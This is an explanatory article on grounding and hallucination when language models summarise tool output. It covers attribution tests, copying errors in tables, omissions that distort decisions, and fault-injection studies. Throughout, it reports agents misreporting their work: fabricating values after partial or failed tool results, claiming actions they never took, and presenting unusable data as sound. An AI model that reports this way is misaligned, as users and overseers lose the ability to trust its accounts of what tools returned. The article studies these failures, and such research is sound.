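# Grounding rules and hallucination control when language models summarise tool outputs

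## What it means for a summary to be grounded in tool output

A large language model on its own cannot look anything up. It can write about last night's server errors or a customer's balance only from patterns learned in training and the text it is given. Developers therefore connect models to tools, which are ordinary programs that search a log, query a database or read a file. The tool returns its result as text, which the model reads before writing an answer for the person who asked. Engineers call a model that works this way, often over many tool calls, an agent.

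A summary is grounded in tool output when every factual statement in it follows from what the tool returned, such as log lines, database rows or file contents. A fabrication is a wrong or unsupported value or event stated as fact. The user usually sees only the summary, so they can't tell a figure the model copied from a database row from one it made up. Sums, guesses at causes and statements about what the tool did not find fall between copying and fabrication, and they need more care.

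### How a tool call works

Anthropic and OpenAI document nearly the same procedure for tool use. The developer sends the model the user's question and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that defines the inputs it accepts. If the model needs a tool, it replies with a structured request containing the tool's name and the values to pass to it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model runs nothing itself. The software around the model, known as the runtime, executes the tool and sends the result to the model in a new message. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the procedure into five steps, ending with the model's final response. The model may instead make another tool call, in which case the cycle repeats.

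The model sees the schema the developer wrote for a tool and the result the developer returned, but not the code that produced the result. If that code stops after the first five matches, the model can learn of the limit only from the result text or the tool's description. OpenAI lets developers choose the format of the result text and relies on the model to interpret it. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a result message contains an identifier that ties it to the request, along with optional content and an optional error flag. If a search crashes, the developer can therefore send a valid message with an empty result and no error flag, which the model cannot distinguish from the result of a search that ran and found nothing.

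*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) uses the term "tool output formatter" for the code that turns a tool's internal result into the text the model reads. Information can therefore be lost or added at four stages: the request, the execution, the formatting and the writing of the answer.

An error in the request to a tool is easy to overlook because the tool hasn't returned anything yet. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent on a manufacturing platform that was asked about defect trends at a factory's bonding station. The model wrote a database query for a station called BOND-1, which did not exist; the bonding station's identifier was S4. The database correctly returned zero rows, but the model took this to mean that the station had recorded no failures and reported excellent quality. The bonding station in fact had the highest rate of defect reports on the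 line that week.

Execution can lose data too, since many tools are thin layers over somebody else's service. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) follows the chain from the agent through a wrapper (the code that presents an outside service as a tool) and the service's programming interface to the underlying resource. In one example, the interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent reports on "the records" as if it had them all. A formatter may then leave out any mention of a limit that the tool applied. Finally, the model can drop a qualifier or add a detail of its own when it turns the text into prose.

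### A search of a log

The following example is constructed, and small enough to check by eye. Someone asks an agent what went wrong in an online shop's checkout service between two and three in the morning. The agent searches the service's log for 02:00 to 03:00, and the tool returns this text:

```
showing 5 of 48 matches
02:14:07 WARN  pool at 95%
02:14:31 ERROR db timeout order=1181
02:14:33 ERROR db timeout order=1182
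02:15:02 ERROR db timeout order=1184
02:16:40 INFO  pool restarted
```

The pool is the set of open database connections that the service shares among requests. A "db timeout" means a request reached its time limit while waiting for the database.

The agent's summary makes five claims: order 1181 timed out at 02:14:31, three orders failed, the full pool caused the timeouts, there were no payment errors, and an engineer restarted the pool.

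Only the first claim in the summary is safe as written, although it reads like a competent incident note. The output shows five of the 48 matches. Those five lines span two minutes and 33 seconds of the hour, and nothing in the output indicates how the tool picked them.

### Supported and true

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) count a statement s as supported by a source P if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to P, s". "According to the tool output, order 1181 timed out at 02:14:31" passes if the output records that timeout, but "According to the tool output, an engineer restarted the pool" fails if the output doesn't show that anyone did. The test doesn't check whether s is true, because Rashkin and colleagues treat the quality of the source as a separate matter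 that needs its own measure.

They also insist on completing a statement before testing it. "He was 25 years old" can't be tested without knowing who he was and when, so in their example they test the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out. Summaries of tool output are full of sentences that leave out such details. If the question was about a particular hour, "Three orders failed" means that three orders failed in that hour, and five lines out of 48 cannot support that.

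A claim can be true but unsupported by the tool output, or supported but false. If a summary says that an on-call engineer restarted the pool, and the output reads only "pool restarted", the claim is unsupported even if an engineer did restart it, because an automatic health check could have done the same. The model guessed. On a night when the health check restarted the pool, the same guess would be wrong, and the reader would see no difference.

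Suppose instead that the formatter had left out the line "showing 5 of 48 matches". The five entries would look like the entire result, and the claim that three orders timed out between two and three o'clock would count as supported. But the claim would be false if the hidden matches contained thirty more timeouts. Jeffries makes the same distinction between a supported answer and a correct one. The grading rules in *ParaAgent* (2026), which covers training agents to make parallel tool calls, explicitly count an agent as faithful when it passes on a wrong or incomplete result as returned.

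This is the standard a model can meet with only the tool output to go on, though it may seem low. Whether the log is complete and the formatted output states its limits depends on code that the model never sees. An instruction to stay within the evidence can at best ensure that the tool output supports the summary, because the summary's truth also depends on the tools working correctly.

Researchers on automatic summarisation drew the same distinction earlier, calling the two properties faithfulness and factuality. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) define faithfulness as staying consistent and truthful to the source provided, and factuality as being based on fact, judged against world knowledge. They took the distinction from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which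 includes an example of a summary that is factual but unfaithful. A news article about the race for mayor of London never mentions the year of the election, but one model's summary correctly supplied "2016". *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021) calls such details factual hallucinations. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document in which the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where they took place according to the document and answers Paris, its answer is true of the world but unfaithful to the source.

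The survey by Ji and colleagues also separates two ways of being unfaithful. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as "order 1182 timed out at 02:14:31" would contradict the log. An extrinsic one goes beyond the source, which neither confirms nor refutes it, and the engineer is of this kind. (The terms have shifted since: for Bang and colleagues, "extrinsic" means inconsistent with the model's training data.)

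Maynez and colleagues held that a summariser may add background knowledge if the additions are factual and improve the summary. This is reasonable for news, where a model may well have learned the relevant facts in training, such as when London elected a mayor. The argument mostly fails for tool output. A model cannot have learned in training who restarted a connection pool at 02:16 this morning, and when the data are private or recent like this, an unsupported detail can be true only by chance. General knowledge can still help readers of this log, for example that an exhausted pool can cause timeouts, as long as the summary does not present that possibility as something the log recorded.

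### Five kinds of claim

Different claims need different evidence. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, sorts an agent's statements by source, using categories borrowed from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy. These include direct tool output, inference, absence and claims with no evidence, and each has its own check. The classification below follows the same idea but gives counts their own row, because a count depends on the whole result as well as its individual lines.

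| Claim in the summary | Kind | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1181 timed out at 02:14:31 | Direct report | A line that joins this order, this event and this time |
| Three orders failed | Count | All 48 matches, or a total computed by the tool, and a rule for what counts as a failed order |
| The full pool caused the timeouts | Inference | A reading that shows the pool full, and something that ties the timeouts to it, such as an error message about waiting for a connection |
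| There were no payment errors | Absence | A complete search for payment errors, in a log that records them, with no results |
| An engineer restarted the pool | Invention | A record of who or what issued the restart |

A direct report is the easiest to check, but checking it takes more than finding the right numbers somewhere in the output. *ParaAgent* requires support for the entity, source, date or time, value, relationship, status and any material qualifiers. For example, "Order 1184 timed out at 02:14:33" is wrong even though every value in it appears in the log, because the values come from different lines.

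The count is correct for the lines shown, three of which record timeouts. "Three of the five entries shown are order timeouts" would be grounded. The summary omits the restriction to those entries, and it also changes "timed out" to "failed", although the service may have retried an order and completed it. Sums often depend on unstated premises like these. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of three film running times, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim that the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The arithmetic is right, but the claim also depends on these three films making up the trilogy and on every figure referring to the cinema version.

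Words such as "first" and "only" depend on the whole set of records, as counts do. "The first timeout came at 02:14:31" is a claim about every line in the hour, including the 43 that nobody has seen, even though it looks copied from a single line. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search for information, has a strict grading rule that requires explicit evidence for such claims, as well as for years and quantities.

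The inference that a full pool caused the timeouts starts from a wrong premise, because the log shows the pool at 95 per cent. The warning came 24 seconds before the first visible timeout, which makes the pool a plausible cause, but a slow database could have both filled the pool and delayed the orders. Basu's check for an inference is that its premises exist in the tool output. This check catches the word "full", but it cannot establish the conclusion. The summary therefore needs wording that separates the observation from the guess, such as "the pool was at 95 per cent shortly before the timeouts, which may explain them". Basu counts presenting an inference as a direct finding as a separate error.

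An absence claim, a statement that something did not occur or that a search did not find it, depends on what is missing from the output. None of the five visible entries mentions payments, but the other 43 might, and payment errors might go to a different service's log. Basu's test is whether the tool returned an empty result, and here it returned 48 matches to a broader search. Even an empty result is weaker evidence than it seems. In Chethan's factory, the query for BOND-1 came back empty, but the station it was meant to describe had the worst record on the line. An empty result shows only that this particular query found nothing in the data it covered. Concluding that there were none also requires the right query and complete coverage.

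The engineer is the only outright invention, since the line names nobody. Agents can also claim to have completed steps they never performed, which the survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) calls execution hallucinations. The term includes fabricated tool inputs, so it would apply to BOND-1. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents working with business software, has one error label for claiming an action that does not appear in the trace (the record of what the agent did) and another for claiming success despite evidence to the contrary.

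Claims of this kind have to be checked against the runtime's record of tool calls. If the summary had added "the payment service's log was also clean", a reader could search all 48 matches without learning whether the agent ever opened that second log. The record would settle the question because it contains only one search, of the checkout log. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes a matching distinction between actions that are unfaithful to the task instructions, to the interaction history or to what the agent observed. By that division, the mention of the engineer conflicts with the observations, and the imaginary second search conflicts with the history.

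## How models change data that a tool returned correctly

Suppose the log search had returned all 48 matches and marked them as complete, and the model had every line in its context. The summary could still give order 1182 as 1128, or list 40 matches as if they were all the matches for that hour. It could say that the requests timed out after 30 seconds, a common default that appears nowhere in the log. It could also report every timeout accurately but omit the restart, which would send an engineer looking for a fault that the restart may already have cleared.

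Researchers have measured all of these errors, mostly in separate studies with different units. Some studies count wrong table cells, some count failed answers, and one counts changed decisions, so the same model may have a low error rate in one study and a high one in another.

### Copying fields and rows

When a language model copies a table, it predicts the text again one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, whereas an ordinary program copies the characters directly. The tool output makes the right token very likely at each step but doesn't guarantee it.

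Hoang, in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (2026), measured how often the model in a working AI travel agent miscopied flight data, using 50 flight queries and saved results from real search services. To isolate the copying, Hoang gave the model the list of flights and a fixed instruction to present it, without the traveller's question. Each query ran in four conditions. In three, the model wrote the answer as a Markdown table, as a block of JSON (a common data format), or through a built-in feature that forces the output into a set structure. In the fourth, software sent the data directly to the user without the model rewriting it.

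Mean field fidelity, the share of fields that match the saved results, was 0.87 to 0.89 for the three written formats, so 11 to 13 per cent of cells were corrupted. Times were wrong, names were shortened and rows were missing, all without an error message.

On the largest results, one format silently cut the list short, and another hit a limit on the streamed response and lost the connection every time. The forced structure completed but took one and a half times as long.

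An average over 50 queries doesn't show how errors are distributed across tables. A mean of 0.88 could come from tables that each have about one wrong cell in eight, or from 44 perfect tables and six missing ones. Hoang's scoring rule makes these cases even harder to distinguish, because a table with the wrong number of rows scores zero however accurate the remaining rows are. "Twelve per cent of cells corrupted" therefore doesn't mean that a typical table has errors scattered through it. The two cases need different fixes, and a developer would need a breakdown by table size to tell them apart.

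Hoang (2026) supplied that breakdown in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*. Here the agent had to answer follow-up requests such as "only afternoon departures", so the model had to select the right rows as well as write them down. Hoang took the first 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 rows of the results for six routes and asked the same question each time.

| Rows given to the model | Answers fully correct |
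|---|---|
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 25 | 44% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 6% |

Each figure comes from only 18 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the changes between figures are approximate, but the overall decline is clear. Misunderstanding the question explains little of it, because all 90 matching runs were correct when the same model only interpreted the request and ordinary code filtered and delivered the rows.

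Most of the wrong answers contained real flights. On one route, 42 of the 100 rows were afternoon departures, but the model listed 20, 30 and 34 flights in its three runs. Hoang also audited 99 failed answers from the tests of table size and found that 96 had genuine rows and were wrong only in which rows they selected. In one conversation, the model showed 55 of 74 flights. When the traveller then asked for afternoon departures, the model filtered its own shortened list and returned 45 flights, although there were 11 afternoon departures.

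Partial credit hides failures like these. Across 24 full conversations, the rows the model included matched the source in 82.7 per cent of their fields on average, but only 45.7 per cent of its answers were fully correct. An answer that copies 55 of 74 flights perfectly gets full marks on the first measure, even though the traveller never learns about the other 19.

Counting rows would catch that answer, but not a changed identifier. Hoang found flight codes that the model had garbled or recombined inside otherwise real rows in 25 of 943 answers. For example, BR62 became BR68, and one run altered 24 of the 103 rows it wrote. Such errors are rarer than missing rows but harder to notice, because the altered code still looks like a flight number.

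The size at which accuracy collapsed depended on the model. It was under 10 rows for GPT-4o-mini and between 50 and 100 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a single route's results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was perfect up to 25 rows and still right half the time at 198. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed differently on larger tables, stating the correct number of flights in the prose but leaving out the table. All of these are older or smaller models, and the ordering suggests that stronger ones will handle longer tables. Hoang, who works for the company that runs the agent, did not test whether the newest models have a limit in this range.

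Models can also attach a correct value to the wrong item. *TravelPlanner* (2024), an early benchmark of travel-planning agents, describes agents that had all the information they needed but gave the same flight number to the outward and return flights.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an airline agent, running on Mistral Large 3, that told a customer the original fare had been $131 when the tool output showed $161. The agent quoted $69 for an upgrade, the customer agreed, and the system charged $209. The benchmark scored the episode as a complete success because the booking ended in the expected state. The paper calls the lower fare a fabrication meant to make the upgrade look cheap, but the record can't show a motive, and a copying error followed by bad arithmetic could have produced the same numbers.

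### Remembered values

When a model reports a share price from a tool's output, the many prices for the same company in its training data can interfere with copying the returned figure. The model has no such learned values for last night's order numbers.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests how models handle this conflict, using 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and a mock tool returns a result that contradicts a value the model might plausibly remember. In one example from the grading instructions, a stock-price tool returns $247.83 where training data would suggest about $180. The other 250 tasks are controls that the model should answer without a tool, such as explaining a financial concept.

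For the 750 traps, every answer gets one of four labels. The model may skip the tool. It may call the tool and then fail to use the returned data, which Soni calls Result-Ignore, or call it and add invented structured information, which is Output-Fabrication. Otherwise the use is clean. A rule-based program and two language models label each answer separately, and the majority decides. Soni reports 19 models, including these five:

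| Model | Clean use | Skipped tool | Ignored result | Fabricated output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.14% | 14.17% | 5.48% | 1.20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.84% | 17.45% | 4.30% | 2.42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58% | 24.23% | 11.17% | 2.02% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% |

Not calling the tool was the most common failure for every model except the smallest Llama. Models that did call it usually reported what it returned. The share of ignored results ranged from 0.67 to 5.48 per cent, excluding the two Llama models, which also called tools on most of the control questions.

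Those averages combine subjects with very different rates. The median model among the remaining 17 ignored the result in 12.24 per cent of finance tasks and 0.68 per cent of cybersecurity tasks, or roughly 18 tasks in 150 compared with one. Soni suggests that this is because finance questions ask for share prices, price-to-earnings ratios, market values and similar figures, for which a model already has plausible numbers. That fits the idea of competition from memory, but the size of the gap also depends on how well each model remembers the particular values in the traps.

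Some of the gap may come from the scoring. The figures by subject use only the rule-based program, which checks whether the answer contains the expected value and can reject a correct answer that expresses it differently, as might happen with a market value rounded to the nearest billion. The three raters also agreed least on finance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.51 against 0.71 for cybersecurity (1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). So 12.24 per cent is better read as an upper estimate of how often the median model ignored a finance result than as the rate at which it substituted values from memory. Soni notes that an empty or generic answer can also count as ignoring the result, and that the test doesn't show where a wrong value came from.

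Whatever part of the 12.24 per cent is real occurred even though the finance prompt had told the models that the tool's value was the truth and that they must never replace it with a remembered one.

A model that always defers to the tool will also pass on corrupted results, and in a trap, the price it remembers may even be closer to the real one. But the reader asked what the tool found, and if the model silently corrects the result, the reader can't tell that the two disagreed. Under the finance prompt's sensible rule, the model reports the value as received and then says if it looks wrong. If the log contained "pool at 950%", the summary should give that figure and add that it can't be right.

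### Detail the source doesn't contain

Fabricated output was rare in Soni's test, at 0.13 to 2.42 per cent, but the prompt asked for only the value and one to three sentences of context. A longer summary has more places where a model can add a cause, a date or a job title to make the account read smoothly, like the engineer in the log summary. The large tests of such additions use documents rather than tool output.

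Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard based on more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. Vectara instructs each model to summarise the passage using only the information in it, without inferring anything or drawing on its own knowledge. A detector model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries that fail, so it doesn't show how many sentences in a failed summary are wrong. Refusals don't count, so a model could improve its rate by declining difficult articles. Vectara therefore also publishes the share of articles each model answers.

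When Vectara launched the current set of articles in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3 per cent. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 per cent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 per cent. Rates were higher for longer articles and for more complex ones. Vectara's example of a complex article is a chip manual full of pin names and register settings, which is more like a server log than a news story is.

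FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark, tests more than summarisation. Each of its 1,719 examples combines a document, a system instruction and a user's request. Model judges first decide whether the response properly addresses the request, then whether the document supports the response (Google DeepMind, 2024). An accurate response can therefore fail if it says too little. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2 per cent, GPT-5 69.6 and Gemini 3 Pro 69.0. The remaining 26 to 31 per cent include responses that the judges rejected as unhelpful, as well as hallucinations.

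In the same results, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that models must answer from memory (76.4 per cent against 63.2) but about five points lower on grounding. One pair of models can't establish a rule, but it shows that a model can gain knowledge without becoming more faithful to a document.

These scores are a year old, and the developers have released newer models since. Both tests also count additions and contradictions together, so neither gives a rate for added detail alone. For tool output, the scores are mostly useful as a warning about long, dense material. A model that reports one share price correctly may still make a mistake when it summarises a long technical record.

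### True sentences that mislead

A summary can pass every test described so far and still mislead the reader. For example, the log supports every word of "Orders 1181, 1182 and 1184 timed out between 02:14 and 02:16", but a reader given only that sentence doesn't know that the pool was nearly full beforehand or that something restarted it afterwards. The sentence would also pass the attribution test that Rashkin and colleagues devised, because the test covers only the statements a summary makes.

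Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured the effect of such omissions by testing whether a reader of the summary reaches the same decision as a reader of the original. They used 300 management discussions from the quarterly filings of large American companies and 297 transcripts of earnings calls. One model summarised each document in a fixed number of bullet points. A second model read either the summary or the original and judged the company's prospects as bearish, neutral or bullish, which is roughly a recommendation to sell, hold or buy.

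Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some answers would change even without a summary. Lee and colleagues measured this by having the second model read the original again. The figures below are averages for two models in that role, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, with summaries by GPT-5.4-mini.

| What the second model read | Judgement changed: filings | Judgement changed: earnings calls |
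|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |

Summaries changed the judgement more than four times as often as rereading did, although the rereading rate varies between models. Klement's commentary for investors, *Flippin' heck* (2026), puts the rate for Gemini alone at about 11 per cent for filings and 9 per cent for calls. Gemini still changed its judgement much more often after reading a summary, on 33 per cent of filings. Klement notes that the prompt had asked the summarising models to preserve the direction of the decision as closely as possible.

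A change here means any change of label, including from neutral to bullish. It doesn't show that the first judgement was right. No human analysts took part. Not every summary had to be free of factual errors, so the 31.5 per cent can't all be attributed to omission.

Lee and colleagues' next experiment gives better evidence for omission. They broke the filings into single facts and sorted them into headline results, context and boilerplate. Context covers the caveats, comparisons and offsetting points that help a reader judge how much weight to give a headline result. It made up 25 per cent of the facts in the filings but only 9 per cent of those in the summaries. The researchers then put facts back into the summaries that had changed a judgement. Restoring the missing context brought back the original judgement in 37 per cent of cases, while restoring the same number of boilerplate or randomly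 chosen facts did so in 16 to 19 per cent. The difference was smaller for earnings calls, at 33 per cent against 19 to 27 per cent, but those summaries had also lost less context.

In one of their examples, from a call by the defence company Lockheed Martin, management said the opportunity in Golden Dome, an American missile-defence programme, was fluid and could not yet be quantified. A bullet point that mentioned the opportunity without that qualification would be accurate, but more optimistic than anything the company said.

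The choice of summarising model also affects the judgements based on the summary. Summaries of the same document by two different models led to the same judgement only about 75 per cent of the time. Some models' summaries made judgements more bearish and others made them more bullish, which a reader who sees only one summary cannot detect.

When Lee and colleagues allowed up to 40 bullet points, the second model's probabilities moved closer to those it gave for the original, but its judgement still changed much more often than on rereading. Asking for different content helped more than allowing more space. A prompt to keep the comparison, caveat or offsetting signal with each point, without lengthening the summary, cut changed judgements on filings from 31.5 to 21.2 per cent. On earnings calls the rate fell only from 24.9 to 22.1 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. In the log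 summary, the equivalent would be to mention the pool warning and the restart before listing another order number.

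## What models report when a tool fails, returns part of the data or is never called

A log search can fail, for example because the server times out or rejects the agent's password. It can also return five lines out of 48 and report success. In either case, the agent can try again, look for the missing data elsewhere or tell the user that it couldn't get them. It can also write an ordinary-looking incident summary without them.

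Researchers find out which of these things agents do by breaking the tools on purpose and reading what the agent reports. This method is called fault injection.

### Breaking the tools on purpose

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tests agents in an environment built mostly from real parts. The agents read files in a real filesystem that enforces permissions, query real databases, run commands in a restricted shell and fetch data from a small local web server. They have eight tools and 30 tasks, each requiring two to seven tool calls. Every task has a known correct answer and an alternative way to reach it, so an agent can still succeed when one tool fails.

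The fault occurs on the first call that matches a chosen tool and input. Three of the nine faults are temporary (a timeout, a network error and a locked database), and a retry has a 50% chance of working. The other six persist, including denied permission, missing files and garbled output. In the fault called partial success, the tool returns incomplete or altered data without any error.

The four agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent attempted every task three times under each fault that could apply to that task, for a total of 525 faulted runs per model and 2,100 overall. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared the final answers with the right ones and classified each run as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. A correct answer gives the right result, however the agent reached it. A fabricated answer states wrong or unsupported values. Honest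 failure covers answers that report the data as unavailable, but also runs that state no result or never produce an answer.

These labels are reliable because they are coarse. Two judge models agreed on only 67 per cent of a sample of 216 runs when they sorted them by behaviour, such as retrying in a loop or drifting from the question, but on 94 per cent when they used the three outcomes.

| Model | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
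|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

DeepSeek and Haiku gave correct answers at similar rates, but users would much prefer DeepSeek's failures. When Haiku didn't reach the right answer, it gave a wrong one about half the time, while DeepSeek did so about one time in six.

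The "fabricated" column counts any wrong value, including ordinary mistakes the agent might have made with working tools. Silence counts as honest failure, so the smallest model's 55.2 per cent includes cases where it stayed silent instead of reporting the problem.

The type of fault made a large difference too. These are the results for all four models together:

| Fault | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
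|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success | 38.3% | 39.5% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 55.6% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 6.6% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 60.0% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 58.3% | 27.8% |
| Authentication required | 13.2% | 33.3% | 53.4% |
| Command exits with an error | 11.1% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 58.6% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 55.3% | 38.6% |

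Every model fabricated most often when the tool returned only part of the data. Even DeepSeek, which fabricated in 5.5 per cent of runs overall, did so in 27.2 per cent of these. The 38.3 per cent fabrication rate for this fault probably understates the risk, because in 84 of the 307 runs where the fault was triggered, it changed nothing, for instance because the tool had only one row to return.

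Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault matters more than the model. By their measure, the fault explains about 6 per cent of the variation in fabrication, 1.6 times as much as the model, which explains about 4 per cent. Most of the variation must come from other sources, such as the task, chance, or how a particular model handles a particular fault.

### Accepting half the data as the whole

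In one run, an agent had to add up revenue. The tool returned half of the rows and no error. The agent totalled what it had and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The right figure was $48,750, so the answer was about a third too low.

The figures in the tool output do add up to $32,000. The mistake is in the words "across all rows", which nothing in the output contradicts. Kaynar and colleagues count the answer as fabricated because they grade against the truth. Judged only against the tool output, the answer is supported but false, which makes it closer to the log search with its "5 of 48" line missing. An agent could still have caught the gap by requesting a separate row count and comparing it with the number of rows it received.

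In web responses, the fault rescales numbers instead of removing rows. An agent would have to compare the response with another source to notice the change, unless the new figure was absurd.

The researchers call the agent's behaviour silent ingestion. The agent accepted damaged output as valid the first time it received it, without retrying or flagging it, and based its answer on it. The researchers contrast this with a more familiar explanation, in which an agent keeps retrying a broken tool, fills its context with confusing errors and finally makes something up as its 20 steps run out.

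Agents that retried most fabricated least, the opposite of what we would expect if that were the usual pattern. Among runs with persistent faults, agents fabricated in 20.7 per cent of runs when they retried a visibly failing call at most once, 11.9 per cent when they retried it twice and 7.0 per cent when they retried it three or more times. In that last group, 82.2 per cent of runs ended in honest failure.

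The type of fault confounds this comparison. Partial data produces no visible failure, so every run with that fault falls into the low-retry group and raises its fabrication rate. Among runs where the tool refused access, fabrication stayed between 11 and 15 per cent however often the agent retried. The retry figures are evidence against the idea that agents fabricate because their retries keep failing, but they don't show that retrying reduces fabrication.

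Kaynar and colleagues also counted how often agents repeated a call that had returned partial or malformed data. Agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8 per cent of those runs ended in fabrication. They repeated it more often in only 55 runs, too few to show whether repeating helps. These faults persist, so the same call would have returned damaged data again.

The best evidence comes from an experiment with 27 tasks that depended on data. The researchers varied only what the tool returned: misleading partial data, a valid but empty result, or an explicit statement that the data were unavailable. They kept the tool, the moment of failure and the persistence of the failure the same.

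| What the tool returned | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 35.2% | 42.0% | 22.8% |
| Empty result | 19.8% | 55.6% | 24.7% |
| Refusal | 16.0% | 60.5% | 23.5% |

Fabrication fell by more than half when the tool returned a refusal instead of partial data. DeepSeek's fabrication rate fell from 25 per cent to zero, but the rate for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, fell only from 37 to 33 per cent.

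The last column shows that agents that met a refusal gave up about as often as the others, which suggests that refusals don't in themselves make agents admit defeat. These agents also found the right answer much more often, presumably because they looked for the other route after being refused. Permission denials produced so many honest failures in the main test largely because agents had little chance of getting around them. The researchers had blocked the obvious repair, changing the file's permissions. When they allowed it, DeepSeek's correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7 to 81.9 per cent.

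In the same study, neither an added instruction to be honest nor a program that checked answers against the tool output helped much when the tool returned partial data, possibly because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't detected.

None of the four models was among the strongest available in 2026, and the two Llama models date from 2024. The strongest models could have lower rates, but there is no reason to expect better reasoning to recover missing rows when the model has no sign that the data is incomplete.

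### Failures marked as success

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found a similar pattern with a simpler design. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values from fictional company systems, such as an account balance or a product's stock level. The model had to call a tool, which returned something unusable on every attempt. It had no other way to get the value, so the only right answer was to report the failure. The main results cover 688 questions, with a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

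A response counted as dishonest if it presented a value or gave a false reason for withholding one, such as claiming that the agent had no access to balances when it had a tool to look them up. Overall, 14.1 per cent of responses were dishonest, nearly all because they presented a value.

When the tool returned an error status, the rate was zero in 172 questions. When the status was "ok" but the value was unusable, the rate was 45.3 per cent for a value replaced by a redaction marker, 23.3 per cent for corrupted text, 18.6 per cent for outdated or expired data and 8.1 per cent for an empty result. When the model passed on such values, it almost always presented them as sound. Across all the prompts tested, only one response in 5,111 gave a value with a warning that it might be unreliable.

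The 45.3 per cent may include responses that invented nothing, because Sethi and colleagues also count a response as fabrication when it repeats the damaged text as the answer, as in "Your balance is [REDACTED]". That is a bad answer, but it is much less likely to fool the customer than an invented balance of $4,182.30.

Truncated output was the least harmful of the disguised failures in the study by Sethi and colleagues, at 3.5 per cent, whereas partial data was the worst fault in the study by Kaynar and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the effect of missing data depends on the question. Sethi and colleagues cut the output off before the one value the user wanted, so the model had nothing to report. Counts, sums and rankings are especially exposed because a model can compute them from whatever rows arrive, such as a total from half a table of sales. In the log, the model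 can count three timeouts in five lines as easily as in 48.

Complete and accurate data can mislead in the same way if they relate to a different question. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, changed one input in an agent's first tool call after the model had written it, so that a request about London, for example, became one about Manchester. The agent received a correct result for the wrong city. It could have noticed and called the tool again, but rarely did. In 376 runs where no call produced an error, 71.0 per cent of answers were wrong, compared with 26.3 per cent when the same models did the same tasks without interference.

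Models also create this situation themselves. Chethan, whose agent had praised a factory station based on an empty result, later ran a controlled test of 72 tool calls with no restriction on identifiers. The model made up 43 per cent of the identifiers it used.

### Checks the model could have made

A summary can have gaps even when every tool works, if the model skips a check it could have made. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) isolated this behaviour in small artificial puzzles.

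Each puzzle has a table of five candidates and a rule for who qualifies. One field that could change the result is marked as not supplied, which the prompt defines as unknown, not false. Under the prompt's rules, the model may not make assumptions, but it can make one tool call to look up the field, whose exact location is given. It must finish by either naming the single qualifying candidate as established or stating that the answer is not established.

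In one puzzle, a candidate needed YES in three fields. Lucas had all three. Emma had two, and the value of her third field was missing. If it was YES, both qualified and there was no single correct answer. The written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, included this possibility. It then excluded Emma because her third field was unconfirmed, and the model answered "Lucas" without looking up that field.

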